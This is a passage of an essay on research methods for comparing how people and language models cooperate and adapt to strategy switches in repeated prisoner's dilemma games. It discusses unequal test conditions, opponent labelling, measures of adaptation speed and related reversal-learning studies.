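The results of Singh and colleagues have no AI-against-AI row, so readers can't tell whether people find the AI opponent harder to adapt to than a model would.

When two models play each other, the opponent is often a copy of the player, with the same habits. If neither copy ever defects first, they will cooperate throughout, and researchers will learn nothing about how they respond to defection. If one defects by accident, they may get stuck in the alternating pattern shown in the earlier table, where tit-for-tat was in effect playing itself.

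In 2023, Kasberger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play against itself. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, the two players cooperated at high rates that hardly changed with the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating. The results might have been different if GPT-3.5 had faced a partner that took advantage of it. Testing a model against several others, as well as against a copy of itself, would show how much its play depends on having an identical partner.

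### People with GPT-5.2, and with one another

Anwar and Georgalos tested more of these conditions than Singh and colleagues did, and they varied whether the players could talk. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI or another participant.

| Partner | Chat | People's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
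| Another person | Before every round | 76% |
| Another person | None | Not tested |

A single exchange of messages before the game made a large difference, and further chat added almost nothing. The researchers think this is because GPT-5.2 nearly always starts by cooperating and rarely defects first, so there is little need for later messages to restore cooperation.

With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Across all games, both players cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds with the AI and 69 per cent with another person. This 14-point difference is not a measure of people's behaviour alone, because it also depends on how their partners behaved.

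People seemed to follow different strategies with human and AI partners. To estimate the strategies, the researchers assumed that each person followed one of six rules with occasional slips, then calculated which mix of rules best fitted the moves. When players could chat before every round, tit-for-tat accounted for 40 per cent of people's play against other people and none of their play against the AI. Always cooperating accounted for 15 per cent against people and 40 per cent against the AI.

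The evidence for the second contrast is weaker. The strategies tit-for-tat and always-cooperate lead to the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16 per cent of rounds with the AI came after a defection, compared with 28 per cent of rounds between people. Someone who was ready to retaliate but never had cause to would look like an unconditional cooperator. The AI's cooperation may therefore have hidden some of the reciprocity in its human partners.

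The experiment also can't show whether talking helps more with an AI than with a person, because it didn't include games between people who couldn't chat. Anwar and Georgalos point to an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people who played each other with the same payoffs and no chat cooperated 26 per cent of the time. Anwar and Georgalos warn against comparing that figure with the 49 per cent for people playing GPT-5.2. In the earlier experiment, one move in ten registered as its opposite, which makes cooperation riskier.

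The games being compared also differed in ways other than the partner. The games in which people chatted with GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster, and the other two sets in Birmingham. The researchers expect the change of laboratory to make no difference, since the students and procedures were similar. People had 120 seconds per round to chat with the AI but 40 seconds to chat with one another, because the AI's replies took time to arrive. GPT-5.2 also started each game with no memory of earlier ones, while human partners remembered theirs.

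### Telling people that they face a machine

People's beliefs about an opponent can change how they play, even if the opponent stays the same. To measure this, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told about half of their 698 participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot. They misled the rest, telling them that a bot was a person or that a person was a bot.

Overall, people cooperated slightly more with bots (46 per cent) than with people (41 per cent). But when a bot's partner knew that it was a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which cancelled out the bot's advantage. This effect was not clear in the first round but had appeared by the second. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

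The label also changed the opponent that people faced. People who knew that S++ was a bot defected more often, so the payoff it expected fell further than it did with people who did not know.

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed only the opponent's label. Thirty people played 50 rounds each against what they believed to be a human, a rule-based AI and a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves in all three games. People cooperated 54.0 per cent of the time with the "human", 47.5 per cent with the "rule-based AI" and 47.7 per cent with the opponent labelled as a language model. The preference for the "human" came mainly from the 15 men. In 1970, O'Grady had similarly found that men cooperated more with an opponent they believed to be human than with one they believed to be a machine.

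Beliefs can affect adaptation as well as cooperation. In another experiment O'Grady describes, high-school students reacted strongly to a change of strategy when they thought they were playing a friend, but hardly at all when they thought they were playing someone they disliked. In one of Sermat's experiments, an opponent defected for 50 rounds and then cooperated for 20. People cooperated more in response if they had learned beforehand that the opponent was free to change its strategy.

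Telling people that they are playing a machine does not always make them cooperate less. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, participants knew that they were playing an AI, and once they could talk to it, they cooperated with it at least as much as with one another. The size and even the direction of the effect may depend on the machine, the people and whether they can communicate, so researchers can't correct for it by adjusting their results by a fixed amount.

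Researchers can describe the opponent to people and models in the same way, or vary the description at random for both. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model's prompt mentioned only "an opponent". If the human participants knew or guessed that they were playing against machines, they believed something about their opponent that the model's prompt did not state, even when both faced the same program.

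## Giving people and models the same task

Even when a person and a language model face the same opponent, they may not be doing the same task. One may have a written record of every round while the other relies on memory, or only one may have practised beforehand. If the model had the record or the practice and adapts sooner, that advantage could be the reason.

### Ability and test conditions

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they actually do in a test. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the right word. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction when they compare people with machines. Babies, for example, know that things fall, because they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one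 that rests on a surface. They still drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

Sometimes the ability really is missing. Researchers once taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to see whether only the shape of its throat kept it from speaking. Nim learned some signs but never learned the grammar.

Language models have also been put at a disadvantage by unequal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

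The problem is harder to spot in a repeated game because most moves aren't clearly right or wrong. A player who keeps cooperating with a defector may have misread the history, forgotten it, or decided to be generous.

### Instructions and warnings

Extra instructions or examples usually help whichever side gets them, so the simplest safeguard is to give both sides the same text, with as few changes as possible. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) kept the human instructions almost word for word, but replaced a request to answer quickly with a list of the possible answers. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models the script of an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment with people. They told each model in the prompt that it was a UCLA undergraduate who would earn a dollar for every 200 points.

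That last detail probably doesn't make a model play like a student. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that giving models facts about a participant, such as age and nationality, made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's choices.

Warning players that the opponent may change is particularly valuable. Suppose an opponent cooperates except for a mistake in one round in 20, but also has a one-in-20 chance each round of switching to always defecting. After one defection, a player who has been told these odds should think a mistake and a switch about equally likely. After a second defection in a row, a switch is 23 times as likely as two mistakes.

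A player who puts the chance of a switch at one in 1,000 should still consider two mistakes more likely at that point, by more than two to one. A switch becomes the better explanation only after a third defection, by about eight to one. The warning therefore lets a player recognise the switch one round sooner, compared with a total gap of 1.7 rounds between people and the model in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

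Researchers can warn both people and models in the same words, or warn neither. Warning neither is less equal than it seems, because people who have taken part in other experiments may expect a trick.

### Memory

A model often has every earlier move in its prompt, while a person may see only the last round on the screen. This normally favours the model. Against grim trigger, someone who defected in round 4 and has forgotten it by round 20 can't work out why the opponent keeps defecting.

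Giving people a written record to reread can change whether they outperform a model. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, asked 120 people questions, such as who had kissed whom, about convoluted statements. Those who could reread the statement got 85.2 per cent right, and those who could not got 73.0 per cent. GPT-4 scored 81 per cent and another model, Falcon, 76 per cent, both between the two human scores.

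However, giving a model more history can make it play worse. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. With only the last ten rounds in its prompt, it learned to defect and kept defecting. With the full history, it started to defect but gradually returned to cooperating, and from about round 50 it cooperated all the time. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played the same way with either prompt.

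Researchers can equalise memory by showing people the same record the model gets, including any running totals, or by cutting the model's record to what people see. The record's layout may also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests models in the prisoner's dilemma with the history presented as a table or a story, and with or without summary statistics.

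### Practice and order

Practice games favour people, who carry what they learn into the next game. One remedy is to let each person play only once. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) gave each person one passage in a reading task, because GPT-3 couldn't learn from one passage to the next. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) also gave each person a single question, but acknowledges that this is perhaps contrived, since people in experiments often get practice trials first. With three opponents, letting each person play only once also takes three times as many people as having everyone play all three.

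The alternative is to put a practice game in the model's prompt. In either case, the practice opponent should differ from the test opponents, or players will learn how to respond to those opponents while learning the task.

When each person plays all three opponents, the order matters because people who meet the single-switch opponent last have already practised, while those who meet it first may later look for a switch in games that don't have one. Three opponents can appear in six orders, so 12 people could cover each order twice. Singh and colleagues used 10 people in their experiment, which can't be divided evenly among the six orders.

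Balancing the order of opponents stops practice from favouring one opponent over another, but people still get more practice than a model that starts each game afresh. Researchers could compare only first games, though ten people would provide just three or four of these per opponent, or they could have the model play all three games in one continuous chat. Zheng and colleagues ran their conditions in one order and then in reverse to check for learning.

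### Time and money

A time limit hurts people's performance. The nearest equivalent for a model is a limit on how much it can write before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out the steps. A prompt that demands a one-word move may therefore handicap a model much as a ten-second clock handicaps a person. Nobody knows what word limit matches a given time limit, so it makes sense to test both people and models under tight and generous limits and see whether the ranking changes.

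Payment is hard to match because only people can spend the money. People who earn nothing for their points may play carelessly or simply try to beat the opponent, which makes the model's payoff look better. An instruction to maximise points also tends to favour the model on payoff, since people may not share that goal. Even someone paid for every point can give some up to be fair. The closest match is to pay people by the point and give both sides the same sentence about the goal. Researchers who mention money to the model, as Zheng and colleagues did, can leave out the mention in half the runs to see if it matters.

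The wording of the goal can turn the game into a different one. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) includes a prompt for a three-player version that promises a bonus to the highest scorer and says the lowest will be "shut down and decommissioned". This makes a player's rank matter more than its points, so players have much less reason to choose mutual cooperation, which leaves everyone tied. People paid for each point would be playing a different game from models given this prompt.

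### Invalid answers

A person with two buttons can only cooperate or defect, but a model can reply with neither. The same three-player prompt makes "cooperate" the default move. If a model tries to defect in every round but gives an unusable answer in one round in ten, this kind of default raises its recorded cooperation rate from 0 to 10 per cent. Gao and Raffo avoided this by asking again until they got a usable letter, but asking again hides how often the model failed unless researchers also report the failures.

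Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies can also compare the probability of each move directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this may reveal the relevant ability in a model that cannot answer in the required format.

With people, the equivalent decision is whom to exclude. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* dropped 513 of its 1,156 participants for failing an attention check, while GPT-3 passed a parallel check on 86 per cent of items. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) had only three of its 120 participants fail the attention check, but excluded 1,056 of GPT-4o's 3,840 answers because they failed the check or weren't proper answers.

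Excluding answers tends to make whichever side loses more of its bad answers look better. A fair rule would give both sides one reminder, then apply a default move announced in advance. Researchers should also report how often they used the default, and the results with and without exclusions.

### Recognising the game

Singh and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Many people have never heard of that game, but models have been trained on a great deal of writing about it, including accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, so the name works as an extra instruction for them.

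Recognising the game doesn't always help a model. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the reasons Google's Gemini gave for a move when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. Gemini named the game, cited tit-for-tat's good record and argued for cooperating, saying the match would last 4 rounds on average. The correct figure is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33 rounds. Gemini got the most important rule wrong, the one for ending the match. Four would be right if 75 per cent were the chance of continuing.

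The names of the moves can have an even larger effect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four models played against copies of themselves. When the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated nearly all the time, whatever the payoffs. When they were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two moves erratically. One model cooperated 2 per cent of the time in the named game and 100 per cent of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. Each condition had only a handful of runs, but these differences are too large to ignore.

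Neutral wording is the obvious remedy, and Gao and Raffo never mentioned prisoners or the name of the game. But neutral wording can't hide the game's structure, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are almost as well known as the name.

A stronger test is to change the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version in which cooperating always earns more, so a model that repeats the textbook answer loses points. A model counts as following the new payoffs if at least 70 per cent of its decisions fit them, and as repeating the textbook answer if 30 per cent or less do. But a model that cooperates by default would pass without using the payoffs. Detecting this would require a second version in which cooperating is a mistake.

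New payoffs can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether a player recognises the game. Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number does not change the best response. Yet *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found frequent defection when the stakes were very low, while one model, Mistral Large, defected more as the payoffs rose.

The best approach is probably to give both people and models a familiar version of the game and a new one. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* did this with stories about rule-breaking, some already published online and others newly written to match. If only the model's answers change between the old and new material, familiarity is the likely reason. Researchers can also ask people at the end whether they knew the game.

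### Words about the future

Identical wording can still affect people and models differently. Zheng and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same game. One specified a single round, and the other gave a probability of continuing, as for a longer game, but set it to zero. The table shows how often players cooperated. The figures for people come from Pedro Dal Bó's earlier experiment.

| Player | One round announced | Zero chance of another round |
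|---|---|---|
| **People** | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| **Six models, average** | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |

People treated the two descriptions alike. The models' average doubled, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future may prompt models to cooperate even when there isn't one. But nearly all of the rise comes from the two Claude models, and DeepSeek-V3's percentage fell. Each model's percentage also seems to be based on only 32 choices. It is safer to conclude that some models of that generation reacted to the wording than that language models in general do.

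Mentioning the probability affected the models' cooperation more than its size did. When the probability increased from 0.5 to 0.75, people's cooperation rose from 27.4 to 37.6 per cent, while the models' stayed at about 38 per cent.

### Checking that players understand

A quiz on the rules can reveal some of these misunderstandings before they affect the results. Fontana and colleagues quizzed the models of 2024 in every round of three 100-round games, and reworded the prompt until Llama 2 did well. The same prompt then worked for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. They admit that they relied only on experience and instinct when rewording it. Asking the model to think step by step, which often helps with other tasks, did not improve its answers.

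Passing the quiz doesn't guarantee sensible play. Llama 2 could report the history accurately, yet when the prompt included all of it, the model went back to cooperating with an opponent that always defected. Fontana and colleagues settled on ten rounds of history partly because Llama 2 then defected as it should. That is reasonable for studying a model at its best, but it also means they adjusted the test until the model gave the expected answer. People in a comparison would need the same quiz and a similar chance to have confusing instructions rewritten.

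### What researchers report

Readers can judge this only if researchers describe how they tested people, and researchers often don't. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduce benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of the 101, only 49 gave any human result for comparison, 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, and one stated a time limit.

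They then showed why such details matter by testing 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, 13 of 20 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, only 6 of the same 20 models did. On one benchmark, human accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between conditions.

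*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes a related complaint: researchers scrutinise the machine's score closely but rarely ask how they chose and scored the people. Guidance does exist. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, proposed standards for the human half of such comparisons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a checklist for reports on dangerous capabilities in AI, which asks for:

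- who the people were and how researchers recruited them
- statistics on how they performed, and any differences between their test and the AI's
- how researchers got them to perform, which covers matters such as instructions and incentives.

McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues about reports that call a model "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. All these points apply equally to cooperation games. Singh and colleagues give the number of people, the type of platform and the results, but say little about how they got people to do their best.

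### Identical conditions or suitable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether people and models should get identical conditions or the conditions that suit each of them. The main argument for identical conditions is that if both sides get the same text, record and time, nobody can quietly tune the test in favour of one of them. Once researchers make allowances, they can explain away almost any failure as a problem with the prompt.

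The argument for using conditions that suit each participant is that identical materials don't always make an identical task, as the zero-chance game shows. Firestone compares this with research on rewards, in which rats work for water, children for stickers and adults for money. Giving all of them dollars would be equal treatment, but it would be pointless, as would paying a language model.

Firestone also answers the worry about excuses by pointing out that some differences remain after every reasonable allowance. Nine image-recognition programs did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and neither the choice of answers nor human eyesight could explain the gap. Researchers can test an allowance by checking whether the gap shrinks once they make it.

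Researchers can test people and models under identical conditions to see how they behave with the same information and limits, or under conditions suited to each to see what each can do when the test doesn't hinder it. Someone deciding whether to let a model handle a negotiation may need a third comparison, between a person with ordinary notes and memory and a model with its usual prompt and full log. Because the conditions would be deliberately unequal, this comparison wouldn't show much about which of them learns better.

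Which version of a model to test also depends on the research question. Binz and colleagues compared models with records of more than 200,000 people in psychological experiments. They found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting what people do. A researcher who wants a stand-in for human players might therefore choose the raw version, but studying how a chatbot will treat its users requires testing the chatbot itself.

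When it isn't clear whether a condition explains a gap, researchers can vary it for both people and the model. If people with a written history adapt as fast as the model, and a model that sees only the last round slows to the speed of people without a history, memory explains most of the gap. Singh and colleagues withheld the opponents' strategies from people because the model didn't have them either. That reasoning supports identical conditions, but they don't say whether people could see the earlier rounds, as the model could. Their 1.7-round gap could therefore reflect a difference in learning or only a difference in access to earlier rounds.

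## Adaptation speed

In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model took 3.7 rounds to adjust to a switch in the opponent's play, and people took 5.4. The gap could have arisen in several ways, which a single count of rounds doesn't distinguish. A player has to notice that the opponent has changed, decide to play differently, and then keep playing that way. One player may notice at once but still cooperate for a few rounds in the hope that the opponent will start cooperating again. Another may retaliate immediately but return to cooperating two rounds later.

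The number also depends on what counts as having adapted, and that differs from one switch to the next.

### A target for each switch

The obvious target is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against the new rule over the remaining rounds. The targets below assume the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Opponent before | Opponent after | Target after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Defect |
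| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, if the game will last |
| Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, if the game will last |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect, as before |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | Defect, as before |

In the last two rows, a player who only wants points has no reason to change anything. These switches can show whether players react to an opponent's behaviour, but not whether they adapt in a way that earns them more points.

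Steady cooperation with tit-for-tat is the better strategy when the continuation probability p is above 2/3. This threshold is higher than the 0.5 for grim trigger because tit-for-tat is more forgiving. A player can defect, make up with one cooperative move, and defect again, which earns 5 and 0 alternately, or 5 / (1 − p²) on average. Steady cooperation earns 3 / (1 − p), which is more when 3(1 + p) > 5. Cooperation is therefore clearly the right target at p = 0.95. If the players know which round is the last, the target is to cooperate until then and defect in the final round.

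Sometimes the target depends on what the player has already done. If an opponent that always defected switches to grim trigger and ignores earlier defections, it cooperates in the first round after the switch. A player who has been defecting will defect in that round too, and the opponent will then defect for the rest of the game. From then on, defecting is the best response, so the player matches the target without having changed. Researchers can handle such cases by calculating the best response in each round from each player's actual history.

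Many studies instead measure recovery, the number of rounds until cooperation returns to its old level. This measure is badly misleading when a cooperative opponent starts defecting every round. The table adds a third player to the earlier example, in which a tit-for-tat program starts defecting in round 11.

| Moves in rounds 11–20 | Points | Rounds until cooperation recovers | Rounds until steady defection |
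|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Cooperates once, defects twice, then cooperates | 2 | 3 | Never |
| Cooperates once, then defects | 9 | Never | 1 |

The recovery measure ranks the players in exactly the wrong order, since the player who didn't notice the switch gets a perfect score and the one who earned the most never recovers. Singh and colleagues measured recovery against the level of cooperation before the switch, at least in their graphs, so a shorter recovery time in their results could mean a quicker return to a losing strategy. The measure makes more sense when an opponent stops cooperating for a few rounds and then resumes.

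The choice of target matters a great deal for an older result about GPT-4. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in every later round against an opponent that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the next nine. It did the same under most of the alternative wordings the researchers tried. If adaptation is measured by whether cooperation recovers, GPT-4 failed to adapt.

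The opponent in this game cooperated from round 2 on whatever the player did, so defecting was the best response, and GPT-4 adopted it immediately. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0. GPT-4 earned 90 points, while a player who cooperated throughout earned 72.

GPT-4's play looks more like retaliation that happened to score well than an attempt to maximise points. When its opponent cooperated in all ten rounds, GPT-4 did too and earned 80 points, although defecting would have earned 100. It also began cooperating again after a defection once the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes.

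### The fastest possible response

Players choose at the same time in each round. If a tit-for-tat partner switches to constant defection in round 11, a player who has been cooperating still cooperates in that round, earns nothing, and can respond by defecting in round 12 at the earliest. Any person or model that was cooperating therefore makes the lower-scoring choice for at least one round, even if it calculates perfectly.

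Researchers who report the position of the first correct move would give 2 rounds for the same play. They need to state which count they use, because a difference of one round is more than half the gap between people and the model.

A player can reach this floor without recognizing that the program has changed strategy, because tit-for-tat automatically defects in round 12. To separate quick recognition from quick retaliation, researchers can add games in which the program defects once by mistake and then carries on as before. A player who retaliates after the mistake starts the alternating pattern shown earlier, while one who waits a round restores cooperation at once.

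If players can make mistakes, the one who adapts fastest may not be the best. When a partner first defects in round 11, a cautious player still cooperates in round 12 and defects from round 13 only if the partner defects again. This delays the response to a real change in strategy by one round, but avoids needless mutual retaliation if the first defection was a mistake.

Other switches are impossible for some players to notice. When an opponent changes from always cooperating to tit-for-tat, a player who keeps cooperating sees only cooperation before and after. Cooperating is also the target after the switch, so this player scores 0 rounds. A player who had been exploiting the opponent sees a defection in the first round after the switch and has to start cooperating. A group with more cooperators will therefore have a faster average on this switch.

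An opponent's switch from constant defection to tit-for-tat is even harder to detect. A player who has been defecting sees no sign of the change and can find out only by cooperating, which earns 0 points instead of 1 if nothing has changed. If the opponent has switched, it cooperates in the next round.

How quickly a player discovers this switch depends on how often it runs such tests. If it cooperates once every ten rounds, the first cooperative reply comes between the first and the tenth round after the switch, or after 5.5 rounds on average. With a test every five rounds, the average is 3. A slow result may just mean that the player was reluctant to lose points by testing. If the new rule is grim trigger and counts old defections, no test will reveal the switch.

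### Noisy opponents

Many opponents cooperate only some of the time, so a single defection is weak evidence that they have changed strategy. A player who treats every defection as a change will react quickly but often wrongly. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the reaction.

In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how these two goals trade off. If false alarms come no more than once in every A rounds on average, the delay in detecting a real change is at least about

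ln(A) / KL

rounds, counting from the worst moment at which the change could come. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence against the old behaviour an average round of the new behaviour provides. For an opponent that cooperates with probability p before the switch and q after it, whatever the player does,

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If A = 100, ln(A) is about 4.6. If the opponent's cooperation rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3, KL is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.03, and the formula gives a delay of about 4.5 rounds. If the rate falls only to 0.6, KL is 0.31 and the delay is about 15 rounds.

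The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and its estimate at A = 100 is too pessimistic. The table shows how well a player does by waiting for a given number of defections in a row.

| Defections in a row | Rounds between false alarms | Delay if cooperation falls to 0.3 | Delay if it falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 110 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 6.4 | 24.4 |

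A player who waits for two defections detects the switch in fewer rounds than the formula's figures of 4.5 and 15, with slightly fewer false alarms. In games this short, the formula is therefore a rough guide to how hard a switch is to detect rather than a strict limit. Real players may take longer than either calculation suggests, because they don't know in advance how often the opponent cooperates before or after the switch.

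A person or model that adapts quickly on average may be good at detecting changes or may react too readily. To tell which, researchers need to count false alarms in games where nothing changes.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used such a control in a different setting. Four models worked through a series of scheduling tasks with three interchangeable groups of software tools, only one of which was reliable at any time. At certain points, Ye split each run into copies. In some copies a different group became reliable, and in another nothing changed.

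When an earlier group became reliable again, GPT-5.5 made 52 per cent of its calls to that group and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 53 per cent. In the control copies, which had no change, GPT-5.5 also made 52 per cent of its calls to the reliable group, because it habitually called several groups at once. Its 52 per cent after the change therefore doesn't indicate trouble adapting. DeepSeek V4 Pro did have trouble adapting, since it made 86 per cent of its calls to the right group when there was no change.

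The equivalent in a cooperation game is to include games without a switch and measure them from the round when the switch would have happened. Singh and colleagues' fixed-strategy games could have served this purpose if the researchers had measured them this way.

### Reversals in people and macaques

Psychologists have long used simpler tasks to study how quickly people respond to hidden changes. In reversal learning, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, and the better option becomes the worse one without warning. The player has no opponent to influence or forgive, so a slow response is less likely to be a deliberate choice.

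Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, tested 32 people and three macaques on a version without noise, in which the right option was always rewarded and the wrong one never was. One missed reward was therefore enough to show that the options had reversed. People switched after 96.2 per cent of unrewarded choices, and macaques after 70.7 per cent. People's rate of further errors after the first miss was 0.017, compared with 0.105 for the macaques.

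People can adapt almost as fast as possible when the evidence is clear and nothing else is at stake. If they take several rounds to adapt in a prisoner's dilemma, it may be because the opponent's behavior is ambiguous or because they want to keep cooperating, rather than because they learn slowly.

Sang and colleagues also tested 37 people on a noisy version, in which the better option paid 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. Among rules that switch after a fixed number of misses in a row, switching after two earned the most. A player who switches after a single miss would leave the better option by mistake every four trials on average, while one who waits for three in a row would take an average of 5.5 trials to respond to a reversal. Waiting for two takes 3.1 trials and causes a mistaken switch only once every 20 trials. People chose the better option 71.6 per cent of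 the time, just short of the 73.9 per cent for the two-miss rule.

### People and models on the same tests

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) built a text-based reversal task and gave it to people and language models. In each trial, the player saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answered left or right. After every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words flipped without notice. A player who understands this can correct all four answers after one mistake, while a player who learns each word separately has to get each one wrong first.

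After a single mistake, people answered more than 90 per cent of the next test questions correctly, and open models (those whose weights anyone can download) about 80 per cent. Both figures cover only sessions in which the player had done significantly better than chance on those same questions. Zeng and Wang put the other sessions in a separate group, so the figures don't measure the gap between people and models across all sessions.

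Only 16 per cent of the open models' sessions were in the better group. Across all their sessions, the models answered 45 per cent of these questions correctly, worse than guessing. Zeng and Wang report that people made this kind of rapid inference considerably more often than models did, so the real human lead was much wider than 10 points.

The choice of human sessions also affected the result. Zeng and Wang left out 17 of 58 people because they answered less than 80 per cent of questions correctly. With an average of 23.5 trials between flips, someone who adapts after a single mistake scores about 96 per cent, while someone who makes one mistake per word after each flip, and no others, scores about 83 per cent and would be excluded after a few more slips. The cut-off was meant to remove careless people, but it would also remove many slow adapters. To be included, the models only had to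 do better than chance just before each flip.

An earlier study found the opposite ranking with a different task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 120 people and five models a card-sorting test that psychologists often use to measure mental flexibility. Players had to work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. Players knew it would change from time to time, but not when.

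Over 64 rounds, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. The same four models also completed their first set of eight matches in fewer rounds than people, but the rule had not changed yet, so this doesn't measure adaptation. After finding a rule, people and models failed to keep applying it about equally often.

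The errors after a change are harder to interpret. People made fewer errors by sticking to an old rule than for other reasons, while Li and colleagues report the reverse for every model except DeepSeek-R1. The models may have been slow to abandon old rules, but playing well could also produce this pattern. A player following the old rule will probably get the first card after a change wrong, and players who learn each rule faster meet more changes. A player who takes ten rounds per rule meets six changes in 64 rounds, while one who takes 20 meets three. Errors per change would therefore be a fairer measure than errors per game.

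The models also had an advantage over people because their prompt listed every earlier round, including the reason the model had given for its choice, whereas people had to rely on memory. Li and colleagues included these reasons in the prompt to improve the models' performance on this test.

These two studies used different tasks, models and records of earlier rounds, so neither result refutes the other. Together, they make it unlikely that either people or models adapt faster in general. Most of the evidence on models comes from systems that have since been replaced, and Zeng and Wang found that the larger open models made the rapid inference more often than the smaller ones.

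### Noticing without acting

A player that adapts slowly may have noticed the change but failed to act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate what models observe, what they infer and what they do. They had three open models play repeated two-move games with random payoffs against opponents that chose each move with a fixed probability. The researchers then trained a simple statistical tool to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity.

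Playing the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B closed only about a third of the gap between random and best possible play, although its internal activity contained enough information to close nearly all of it.

This estimate may not be the model's belief, because the tool can show that the information was available but not that the model used it. For an opponent this simple, counting the past moves in the prompt works almost as well. Either way, the models had the information they needed and still chose badly. One trivial reason was that they preferred whichever move was labeled A.

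The gap was smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two moves but reappeared in games with three.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that the estimates responded less to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10, changes in the estimate matched the correct changes less than half as well as at the start. None of these opponents switched, but if responsiveness also declines in switch experiments, a model will take longer to register a switch in round 40 than one in round 5. This is another reason to vary when the switch happens.

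Experimenters who can't look inside a player can ask it, before each move, what it expects the opponent to do. The round in which the prediction changes gives the detection delay, and the time from there to the first move on target shows how long the player took to decide. This works for people and models alike, though it has two drawbacks:

- Asking can change how the player plays. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 coordinated better in another game when it had to predict the other player's move first. Asking only half the players would show how large this effect is.
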